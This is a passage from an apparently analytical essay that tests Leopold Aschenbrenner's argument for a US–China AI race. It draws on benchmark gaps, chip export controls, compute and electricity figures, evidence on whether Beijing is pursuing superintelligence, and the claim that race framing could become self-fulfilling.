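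Benchmarks that have become too easy also hide differences between models. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 got 98.6 percent on a set of mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 got 100. On PortBench, a private test in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can't train their models on questions they have never seen, so PortBench is the better guide to how a model will do on new work. The testers' choices also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 percent lower.

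Kimi K3's results were even more uneven. Within days of its success in front-end coding, CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, published a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome into working attacks. The best American models ran code of their choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack, in 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The tests were narrow, and Moonshot may have cared more about web design than hacking, but hacking matters much more to the race argument.

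The comparisons also leave out models that American labs have built but not released. Anthropic had a version of Mythos, the model behind Fable 5, by early February 2026, according to an independent researcher quoted in Cailian Press' *中国大模型何时能达Fable级别？* (2026), a Chinese news report on when China would match Fable. The public got Fable 5 in June. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, put the gap in April at less than two months for released models and about six months with Mythos included. Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, but the commenter guessed that Moonshot had published K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. Unreleased models matter here because an intelligence explosion would begin inside a lab, with systems that outsiders might not see for months.

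In June, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, expected China to catch up with Fable 5 before the end of 2026 (Shen, 2026, *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*), while Elon Musk guessed the first quarter of 2027. Musk said that matching the benchmarks would be relatively easy, and that matching Fable's "true usefulness" by then would be impressive.

### Did Aschenbrenner underrate Chinese research?

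Some critics of the essay say Aschenbrenner underrated Chinese research by treating theft as the main route to parity. Others say he overrated what China could do with few advanced chips. Both criticisms could be right, since the first concerns algorithms and the second hardware.

The argument that Chinese AI research is strong rests on how much Chinese labs have done with little compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with 4.2 septillion arithmetic operations (a septillion is a 1 followed by 24 zeros). It estimates that GPT-5, released three months earlier, took 66 septillion, about 16 times as many, and that Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, took 500 septillion, about 120 times as many. Yet K2 Thinking scored about 2 points below Grok 4, well within the margin of error, and 5 points below GPT-5. Epoch AI labels both American figures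 speculative, but even if they were several times too high, the difference would be large.

This fits badly with Aschenbrenner's claim about algorithms, even by his own numbers. He expected compute and algorithms each to improve by half an order of magnitude a year, or tenfold together. At that rate, a lab with one-sixteenth of the compute should be about 14 months behind if its algorithms were equally good, and more than two years behind if they were ten times less efficient. K2 Thinking was about seven months behind, so either Chinese algorithms were at least as good as Western ones or Moonshot had outside help.

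Some of the help was legitimate, because Chinese labs can read published research. Some probably came from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly on cyber tasks. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, so a lab copying them would have fewer answers of that kind to train on.

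Aschenbrenner warned about the theft of algorithms and weights, but the security he recommends for them would not stop distillation, because the copier needs only an account. An American lab could stop it by not releasing its best model. If distillation explains much of China's progress, the gap would therefore widen once American labs did this. But distillation can't explain all of that progress. DeepSeek was one of the first companies to build a good reasoning model, and Lambert credits Moonshot with steady work on data, algorithms and the environments in which models practise tasks.

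Nobody outside the governments and companies concerned knows how much China has stolen, and a successful theft of algorithms would look to outsiders much like good research. The public record shows that Chinese labs can build strong models, explain how they did it, and then improve on them. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that they had the engineering skill for large training runs. But he was wrong to think they would need stolen algorithms to stay within a year of the frontier, unless those thefts have already happened.

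### Did he overrate China's chips?

Aschenbrenner estimated that a Chinese buyer paid a little over twice as much as a buyer of Nvidia's H100 for the same performance. He compared the H100 with Huawei's Ascend 910B, which the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made on its 7-nanometre process. The Ascend cost about $17,000 and performed like Nvidia's older A100, while the H100 performed about three times as well and cost $20,000 to $25,000.

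He argued that China could afford much higher chip manufacturing costs. Chips make up 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data centre, and by his figures manufacturing, including memory and packaging, accounts for less than a fifth of what Nvidia charges. In a data centre that costs $100, about $55 goes to chips that cost about $11 to make. If manufacturing cost three times as much, the total would rise to $122. If it cost ten times as much, the total would roughly double, which a determined government could still pay.

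The weak point of Huawei's AI chips was quantity, though it was unclear how many the company could make. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in giving a low number, and some industry analysts thought the real one was several times higher. Not all of the supply was made in China. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in March 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million processor dies for Huawei's Ascend chips, on behalf of companies acting for Huawei.

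Even four times Kessler's figure would leave China far behind. *US vs China*, a website that collects data on the two countries, cites a March 2025 count by Epoch AI of computing clusters equivalent to 850,000 H100s in the United States and 110,000 in China, a ratio of nearly eight to one. The count covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and Chinese clusters may be harder to find, so the true ratio could be quite different. But if Huawei had made 800,000 chips in 2025, each as good as an H100, that year's output would still have been less than the American capacity included in this partial count.

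China has the electricity for very large AI clusters. By official figures, it added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added about 50. Much of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which run only part of the time, so growth in consumption is a better measure. China's consumption rose by about 630 terawatt-hours in 2024, the equivalent of running 70 gigawatts around the clock. The trillion-dollar cluster that Aschenbrenner imagines would need 100 gigawatts, or less than a year and a half of such growth.

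He was therefore right that China could outbuild the United States, but he expected power to limit the largest clusters more than chips would. American companies can buy chips and do struggle to find the power to run them, but Chinese companies have spare power and too few good chips. Cheap electricity partly compensates by letting China run larger numbers of less efficient chips, but only if manufacturers can make enough of them.

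### What export controls have done

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips, and of the machines for making them, to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed weaker chips for the Chinese market, and the US government later restricted those too. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on one of these weaker chips, the H800, which Nvidia could sell in China until late 2023. In December 2024 the US government also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which every leading AI chip needs. A few months earlier, Aschenbrenner had been puzzled that China could still buy it.

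The policy then became less consistent. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, the best Nvidia chip still available to Chinese buyers, then reversed the decision in July. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Cailian Press reported that in June 2026 the government ordered a suspension of foreign access to two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds.

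The export controls have not stopped the gap from shrinking, but they seem to have limited the size of Chinese training runs. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 3.4 septillion operations to train V3 in late 2024 and that Moonshot used 5.8 septillion, less than twice as many, for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max may have used 15 septillion, though that estimate is speculative, and the biggest American runs were still far larger. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was.

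A shortage of chips has probably also pushed Chinese labs to economise. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts say American labs use plentiful Nvidia chips to improve performance, while Chinese labs accept slightly weaker models in return for lower costs. A lab that has learned to be efficient would do better still with more chips, so this evidence doesn't justify the conclusion, drawn by critics of the export controls, that the controls made China's AI industry stronger.

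It is hard to say how much the loosening of chip export controls has helped China. China's lag had fallen from 14 months in May 2024 to about eight at the end of 2025, before any H200s could have made a difference. It fell further in 2026, when Chinese labs may have had better hardware, but they were also improving their methods and learning from American models.

### The measured lead and the two-year lead

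"The US has a lead. We just have to keep it," Aschenbrenner wrote. By Epoch AI's measure, that lead was 14 months in the month before he published, the longest it has been since the index began in 2023. The United States would have to extend its lead to reach two years.

The strongest American model of April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159 on Epoch AI's index. The best model that month from Moonshot, a Chinese company, scored 152. At the recent pace of progress, scores rise 28 points in two years, so a model two years behind GPT-5.5 Pro would have scored about 131, close to the 129 of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

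A generous estimate of the United States' lead is about a year, which adds the four months between Mythos and the public release of Fable 5 to the eight-month lag that CAISI reported for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The six-month safety pause that Aschenbrenner has in mind would use up half of that lead. If the lead is the four months that Epoch AI measured in early 2026, China would be ahead before the pause ended.

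The American lead might grow during an intelligence explosion. Chinese labs could not distil models that American labs kept private, and compute would matter more because every automated researcher needs chips to run on. If the United States still had nearly eight times as much compute as China, as it did in 2025, it could run nearly eight times as many automated researchers. Its progress would not be eight times as fast, because the researchers would duplicate one another's work and wait for the same experiments. Nobody knows how much faster it would be, and the lag between today's public models is not enough to work it out.

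## Is the Chinese government trying to reach superintelligence first?

Most specialists who have written about the Chinese government's policies think that, as of mid-2026, it was not racing to superintelligence. Several Chinese companies are within months of the American frontier and would like to pass it, but that does not show that the government is racing.

A state race would leave traces. The usual models are the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, and China's own "two bombs, one satellite" programme, which produced nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite under Mao. A similar effort in AI would probably show itself in five ways:

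- *Stated goals.* Leaders would name AGI or superintelligence as an aim and treat it as near, at least in the documents that tell officials what to fund.
- *Concentrated spending.* Money and chips would go into a few very large computing clusters.
- *Merged laboratories.* The state would take over rival research teams or make them work together.
- *Secrecy.* The best models would stop appearing in public.
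- *Controls on knowledge.* Officials would stop techniques, and perhaps researchers, from leaving the country.

A government can do some of these things for other reasons, such as protecting an industry. A government that was racing to superintelligence would also try to hide it, so finding no traces of a race is weaker evidence against one than it seems.

### What Beijing says it wants

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, without specifying how capable the AI should be. Officials at the time cared most about facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation, according to *An anon asks the question*, an April 2025 piece from ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology. The piece presents a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic.

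The Believer relies heavily on a Politburo meeting in the spring of 2023, after which China's top leaders called for the "development of artificial general intelligence". But the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, or AI that does many tasks instead of one. A couple of months later, an article in the party's newspaper, the People's Daily, explained the statement using this second meaning and described the technology as still in its early stages. The party often uses such articles to clarify its announcements, so the second meaning is probably the right one. The industry ministry then included "AGI" in a funding round alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects it described would have data centres of 1,024 chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

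Later statements are similar. The newsletter High Capacity points out that Xi Jinping called AI a "strategic technology" at a 2025 Politburo study session on AI but did not mention AGI. In Shanghai that April, he came closer to expecting a sudden change. According to Geopolitechs' summary of a speech by Premier Li Qiang, Xi described AI there as on the verge of explosive growth.

The government's main AI programme, AI Plus, aims to spread AI through the economy. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), an article in the online AI magazine Transformer, reports that the programme contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence. The programme's most urgent goals are to boost growth and cope with demographic problems. The current five-year plan, published in March 2026, does include a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this falls well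 short of an order to build it. In the 2025 plan for global AI governance, officials call AI an "international public good" (full text in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

Xi gave his fullest public account of his views on AI in July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He promised 5,000 training places for developing countries and a weather-warning system for 30 of them. He never mentioned AGI or superintelligence, but he said that AI must always stay under human control and that governments must guard against "loss of control".

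In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular. She doubts he meant quite what Western safety researchers mean by it. In Chinese policy, "control" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

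Speeches to foreign audiences are weak evidence, since a government that was racing would have good reason to talk about cooperation. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, compares the Shanghai speech with the one Xi gave at Davos in 2017, when he presented China as open for business. Within weeks, Beijing was putting economic pressure on South Korea over an American missile-defence system. AI Plus and the five-year plan are better evidence because the leadership uses them to tell ministries, provinces and state banks what to support, and it would have to tell those bodies if it wanted them to pursue superintelligence.

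Some people close to the leadership talk as if China is in a race. Gao Wen, who heads a large state laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the People's Daily in February 2025 that the field was moving from weak AI to strong AI. He called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". But Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of the party's science and technology commission, has said that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition".

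### Money, chips and laboratories

China spends a great deal on AI, but it spreads the money widely. The "megaproject" that followed the 2017 plan put about $300 million into dozens of small research projects. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced a programme of 1 trillion yuan, or about $140 billion, over five years. That is $28 billion a year. ChinaTalk gives the target for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, as $100 billion a year. Stargate's money was for very large computing clusters, while the Bank of China's was also for robotics, low-flying aircraft, biomanufacturing and new materials.

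Private spending was smaller still. Alibaba promised $52.4 billion over three years for cloud computing and AI hardware, the largest such investment by a private Chinese company. That is $17.5 billion a year, about a twelfth of what Amazon, Microsoft and Google together spent in 2024.

The Believer replies that China would build bigger clusters if the United States let it have the chips. This is partly true, since export controls do limit Chinese training runs. But by one estimate China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for ten clusters of 100,000, and scattered them among smaller sites, many of which stood partly idle. A government in a hurry could have pooled them, but Transformer reports that Beijing had still made no concerted effort to do so in 2026.

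Beijing's policy on foreign chips is some of the most persuasive evidence that it is not racing to superintelligence, because the policy slows China's best companies now for a benefit many years away. In *Kimi and Xi*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode recorded in July 2026, Schneider described a government reluctant to buy American chips even when Washington offers them, because it wants Alibaba and ByteDance to rely on Chinese ones. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would probably take every good chip it could get and worry about self-sufficiency later. Beijing may also fear that Washington would cut off the supply again, but that fear is also a reason to stock up.

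The state has not merged the laboratories either. State funds have invested in Z.ai, but it still competes with Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. The government has also sometimes held companies back. Baidu showed its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023, then waited months for regulators to finish their rules and approve it for public release.

### Openness and the October 2026 export controls

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, along with a technical report and important parts of the software used to train it. This was an obvious chance for Beijing to keep its best AI secret, but state media celebrated the release instead. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) contrasted K3 with the "closed" approach of Western companies and reported more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-weight models worldwide.

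This is evidence against a secret race, but weaker evidence than it seems. A country in second place gives away little by publishing, because its rival already has something better. Publishing can also help it win users abroad and undercut American companies' prices. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, calls open source a rare opportunity to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. Beijing would face a harder choice about publishing if a Chinese laboratory were ahead.

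According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, officials had been meeting AI companies behind closed doors since June and were already considering limits, which ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. On October 16, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The public had until November 15 to comment. In the meantime, companies had to register any export of the listed technologies in advance, including a sale that put the technology's owner under foreign control.

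Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reported for the Associated Press that the draft could restrict models with 2 trillion or more parameters, or weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, set out the commerce ministry's own explanation, including the exceptions. The AI rules come to this:

| Treatment | What it covers |
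|---|---|
| Prohibited | Core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data; agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure; AI that writes and alters malicious code |
| Licence required | Models of 2 trillion or more parameters, or with certain world-leading abilities; AI that helps find software flaws; some designs for AI chips |
| Near-automatic licence | Open-source releases; Chinese companies' own data centres abroad; joint research that uses foreign resources |
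| No control | Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers; use of a model through an app, a website or a programming interface |

The draft would do little to stop foreigners from getting Chinese models. Moonshot could apparently still publish a successor to K3 if it filed for a licence first, and foreigners could then download it freely. The ministry expects most AI technology to remain exportable without a licence.

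The draft's AI rules look more like an attempt to protect industries and prevent misuse. The same draft covers five technologies in biomedicine and 12 in solar power, where nobody thinks China is racing for a decisive advantage. In July 2025 the government added battery manufacturing to the catalogue. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, interprets this as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in battery manufacturing. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Chan that the AI rules could be a response to Western restrictions.

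Even so, the draft is the best evidence so far for the Believer. Officials could later tighten a licensing procedure that is nearly automatic now, and companies would have to tell them about a very large model before releasing it. The prohibited category also implies that some Chinese models will be trained on sensitive state data and used by the armed forces. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk noticed a similar hint in guidance that the internet regulator issued to government agencies in October 2025. The guidance barred agencies from putting secrets into AI models not approved for secret material, which suggests that approved ones exist. But most large governments want AI for secret work, which does not require superintelligence.

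### What company founders want

The heads of China's leading AI companies are much more explicit than the government about pursuing AGI or superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Tang Jie of Z.ai has described his company's research in terms of superintelligence and superalignment, and wants to "lead the world".

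These companies' ambitions are distinct from the state's. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, says that the company's ultimate goal is AGI, but he justifies this by the size of the market. He reckons that wages make up half of the world's economic output, so a machine that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. Other executives are less keen, including Robin Li of Baidu, who has said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to reach it. Qian warns in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* that "AGI" is often just a business buzzword in China. Shanghai has an "AGI Bar", whose owners joke that it is all about bubbles, and ByteDance and Z.ai sent flowers when it opened.

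After R1 made DeepSeek famous, Liang met Premier Li and Xi in early 2025 and had a chance to win state backing for his goal. The government report he is said to have discussed with Li then promised wider use of large models, and AI-enabled phones and computers. Hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at the meeting with Xi.

The founders still matter to the race argument even if the party does not share their aims. Their companies keep China within a few months of the United States without a national programme, so the American lead would not grow to two years just because Beijing had other priorities. If one of these companies built a dangerously powerful system, the party could take control of it. But a company cannot pool the country's chips or turn its factories over to new weapons on its own. A government that waited for a company to succeed would start both late,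 and in Aschenbrenner's argument delays of only a few months matter a great deal.

### Where the specialists disagree

ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic won the April 2025 debate, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon, and no sign of a national effort to concentrate resources. It said it would change its mind if the government or major investors pooled resources on a large scale while changing their tone in public.

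The specialists quoted by Transformer a year later mostly agree with the Skeptic. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks this approach suits a country with strong industry and fewer advanced chips. Graham Webster of Stanford sees little sign in China of the American story in which a single laboratory crosses a threshold and begins a new era. Transformer's article attacks the idea of a race and quotes no China specialist who thinks Beijing is in one. But Rendall and colleagues also concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

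One dissenting argument is that someone who looks only for giant language models and clusters of 100,000 chips could miss a serious Chinese programme. Reports by CSET, which the lawyers Katherine Forrest and Scott Caravello discuss in Paul, Weiss' *Embodied Intelligence*, describe support at several levels of the Chinese government for embodied AI, meaning robots and other systems that learn by acting in the world, as a possible path to AGI. One project in Wuhan is a large-scale simulation of society. Several prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, believe that true AGI must be embodied.

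That is a fair warning about the spending test, but it does less to support Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to come from scaling up the current kind of model within a few years. If he is right about the technology, a government that prioritizes robots is taking the wrong approach, at least for now. The decisive contest may come much later than he thinks if the Chinese scientists are right.

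### Would Beijing wake up?

Aschenbrenner has a good reply to this. In 2024 he thought that the Chinese Communist Party had not yet grasped the importance of AGI, and he predicted that it would mobilise once it did. He would therefore expect Chinese officials in 2024 or 2025 to care more about factories than superintelligence, so evidence that they did cannot refute him.

The prediction is also plausible. Governments often ignore a technology until it frightens them, and then move fast. Washington restricted foreign access to Fable 5 in the month of its public release, though it later lifted the restrictions. China already has the power stations, capable laboratories whose founders want AGI, and state banks that lend where the party directs. Xi speaks approvingly of the "two bombs, one satellite" style of mobilisation. The party could change course in months, and if the American government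 had relaxed in the meantime, its lead might be too short to matter.

The reply that China has not yet recognized the importance of superintelligence has no deadline. If inaction means that Beijing hasn't recognized it yet and action means that it has, no evidence could count against the reply. Testing it requires deciding what should have prompted Beijing to act and how quickly it should then have acted.

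The events of 2026 are a reasonable but incomplete test. The US government treated new American models as a matter of national security, and a few weeks later a Chinese company came close to the frontier. The Chinese government clearly noticed. Xi gave the conference speech himself and talked about loss of control, and within three months his government had drafted the export controls. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, thinks officials treated the safety of advanced models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and took it more seriously as the gap closed.

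The party has begun to pay more attention to advanced AI, but so far it has responded with regulation and exports, and there is no public sign that it is racing to build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expected the attention and the race to come together. DeepSeek's success in 2025 similarly led to meetings with the leadership and a rush to put DeepSeek's models into everything from WeChat to air conditioners.

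The absence of visible signs is stronger evidence against a sprint if a sprint would be hard to hide. If someone initially put the chance that Beijing would mobilise in response to the new American models at 30 percent, seeing no signs by October should lower that estimate to about 15 percent. This assumes that a real mobilisation had a 60 percent chance of becoming visible by then, and that outsiders had a 5 percent chance of seeing false signs if there was none. If a real mobilisation had only a 20 percent chance of becoming visible, the estimate should fall only to about 27 percent. Merging well-known companies would be hard to hide, but reserving chips for a secret project inside one of them would be much easier to conceal.

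Timing also limits the test, because the five-year plan came out in March, before the public release of Fable 5, and a large cluster takes longer than a summer to build. More importantly, China did not have its own model like Mythos. Schneider described Kimi K3 as still "pre-Mythos", and said that Beijing's view of AI as a normal technology might be right or might be "three months away from being spectacularly wrong".

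A Chinese model as capable as Mythos would therefore be a better test. ChinaTalk described three ways Beijing might handle one. It could let the company release the model as usual. It could require tests and give ministries and companies time to prepare. Or it could partly nationalise the laboratory, keep the full model for the state and let the public have a weakened version. Zhang, who wrote the third scenario, argues that China could do this because it has so many laboratories that others would soon fill the gap in the market. Her colleague Aqib Zakaria objects that officials would first have to learn how capable the model was, and then abandon the policy of openness that Xi had just endorsed. He, Schneider and Lily Ottinger each put the chance of a state takeover at 15 percent.

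## Does describing AI as a race with China make it one?

Beijing's next steps depend partly on what it sees Washington doing. Some critics of Aschenbrenner's essay fear that if enough Americans describe AI as a race with China, a Chinese government that is not yet racing will start.

The worry that describing AI as a race could make it one predates the essay. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) set out the risks of both talking about a race and running one, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. The worry has since spread well beyond AI researchers. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a June 2026 collection of essays from Cambridge University, whose contributors warn that the framing is powerful mainly because it can be self-fulfilling, whether or not it is accurate.

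The idea that describing AI as a race can make it one draws on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another state feel less safe, and it responds in kind. Suppose the United States builds a huge computing cluster because it fears that China will. Chinese officials cannot tell whether the cluster will be used to design medicines or weapons, so they assume weapons and build a cluster of their own. American officials take this as proof that they were right to worry. Both countries have spent a great deal without becoming safer, even though neither wanted to attack.

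The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell which a country is preparing for. AI as Aschenbrenner describes it meets both conditions. In his account, the first country to reach superintelligence could disarm the other, and a data centre looks the same whether it is meant for attack or defence. A Chinese official who believed Aschenbrenner would have a strong reason to race, even if they trusted the current American government.

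The theory applies only to governments that mainly want to be safe. If the CCP wants to dominate other countries, it will race whatever Washington says, and American restraint will only help it. Beijing could also understand Aschenbrenner's plan correctly and still feel threatened, since the plan is to gain a decisive military advantage over China.

Describing AI as a race with China could create one by alarming Beijing directly, by leading Washington to take steps that Beijing has to answer, or by weakening the people in both countries who want restraint.

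### Alarming Beijing

The political writer Richard Hanania made the argument about alarm in 2024, soon after the essay appeared. He accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence could arrive by about 2027 and give one country a military edge. But he doubts that the Chinese government would prioritize superintelligence without a cue from the United States.

He bases this on a distinction from political science. Officials following a "logic of consequences" choose whatever best serves their country's goals, while those following a "logic of appropriateness" copy their peers. He thinks governments mostly follow the second.

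Hanania's main example is genetics. China is stricter about genetic enhancement than the United States, though supporters of the technology used to warn that China would soon be breeding cleverer children while Western countries held back on moral grounds. When the scientist He Jiankui created the first gene-edited babies, Western ethicists protested and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Hanania thinks that China held back because no other country was going ahead, and that it would probably have taken the technology seriously if Western governments had started discussing it as a security matter 20 years earlier.

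On this view, the essay could do harm even if Xi Jinping never reads it, because officials in Washington may come to take its assumptions for granted and officials in Beijing may then pick them up from Washington.

The genetics example shows that Beijing doesn't always seize a technology that might bring it power. It is weaker evidence that American talk would have changed Beijing's mind, because nobody tried such talk. Americans have also been talking about an AI race since 2017, yet most specialists still thought in 2026 that the Chinese government was not racing to superintelligence. Critics often cite this as evidence that the race is imaginary, but it is also evidence that nine years of race talk had not made it real. Critics can reply that most of the early talk was about AI in general, and that influential Americans began to speak of a race to superintelligence only a few years ago.

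### Steps that Beijing has to answer

The language of a race has reached U.S. policy, which is harder for Beijing to ignore than an essay. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, as Rendall and colleagues report. In January 2025, according to Transformer, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with President Biden's top officials came back to China. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.

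China has responded to some American measures. It has promoted its own chips since the United States restricted sales of the best American ones, and in October 2026 it proposed export controls on AI technology. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, cite reports that China warned its AI leaders not to travel to the United States. Officials feared that Americans might press them for secrets or detain them for leverage in negotiations.

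A security dilemma would produce responses like these, but so would an ordinary trade dispute, and none of them requires racing to build superintelligence. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo argues that Washington's zero-sum view of AI raises the risk of a conflict with China, possibly over Taiwan. That could happen even if Beijing never tried to build superintelligence, because a government that feared falling behind might choose to fight early.

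The essay can't have caused much of this. The chip controls began 20 months before Aschenbrenner published it, and Washington has not followed his advice consistently since. Rendall and colleagues treat the decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China as a sign that the US government is not fully committed to racing either.

### Weakening the case for restraint

American lobbyists use the race to argue against regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer reports that a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the technology industry wanted Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Lawfare quotes a lobbyist who said that in a race with China, a state-by-state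 system "will only slow us down".

Politicians in both parties describe AI as a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". In his testimony, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

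It is harder to show that the argument changes what governments do. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his stated reason was that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by use. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, despite lobbying for it. That December, President Trump gave the ban's supporters part of what they wanted by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

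Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. She told Transformer that one Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one secondhand remark, but it is plausible, because anyone in Beijing who wants limits on AI has to explain why those limits would not help the Americans win. Even so, Chinese advocates of caution had not lost the argument, since Xi warned about loss of control at the same conference a year later.

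The framing also makes it harder to talk to the other side. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the researcher Kristy Loke give other examples in The Wire China: the international network of government AI safety institutes has no Chinese member, and the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names.

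Scholars of international relations call it securitisation when someone presents an issue as a threat to national security so that exceptional measures seem justified. In their review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks attribute the narrative largely to securitisation. Governments have some choice about what they treat as a threat, although Aschenbrenner's name for his outlook, "AGI realism", suggests that the threat is plain to see. Washington could treat the theft of model weights as a security matter, along with models that help people design pathogens, without treating every advance in Chinese AI as one. That choice gets harder if officials first hear about superintelligence as a contest that one country wins and the other loses, because they are likely to interpret whatever they hear later in the same way.

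### Who promotes the race

Ó hÉigeartaigh put the criticism most strongly in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the race to AGI is mostly between American companies. He does not dismiss Aschenbrenner's view of the technology, and thinks it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

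He also worries that some officials will want to win because they expect superintelligence, while others will find that idea far-fetched but still want to stay ahead in an important technology. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision-makers had held very different ideas of what the bombs could do. A government that thinks it is competing over software exports might badly misjudge how far a rival that expects superintelligence would go to stop it.

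*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, then traced how technology companies had used the narrative. One of them set out much of the research in Transformer. In their account, American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017 with China's national AI plan. Technology companies soon cited China to argue against regulation, and defence contractors cited it to ask for military spending. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The companies pressing for more funding included Palantir, which won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI, which got a $249 million deal in 2022.

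Under Biden, officials who thought AGI might be close concentrated on keeping advanced chips from China. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near, so for them winning means getting the rest of the world to use American technology. The table shows how many different policies people have supported by pointing to China.

| Who | What they said | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
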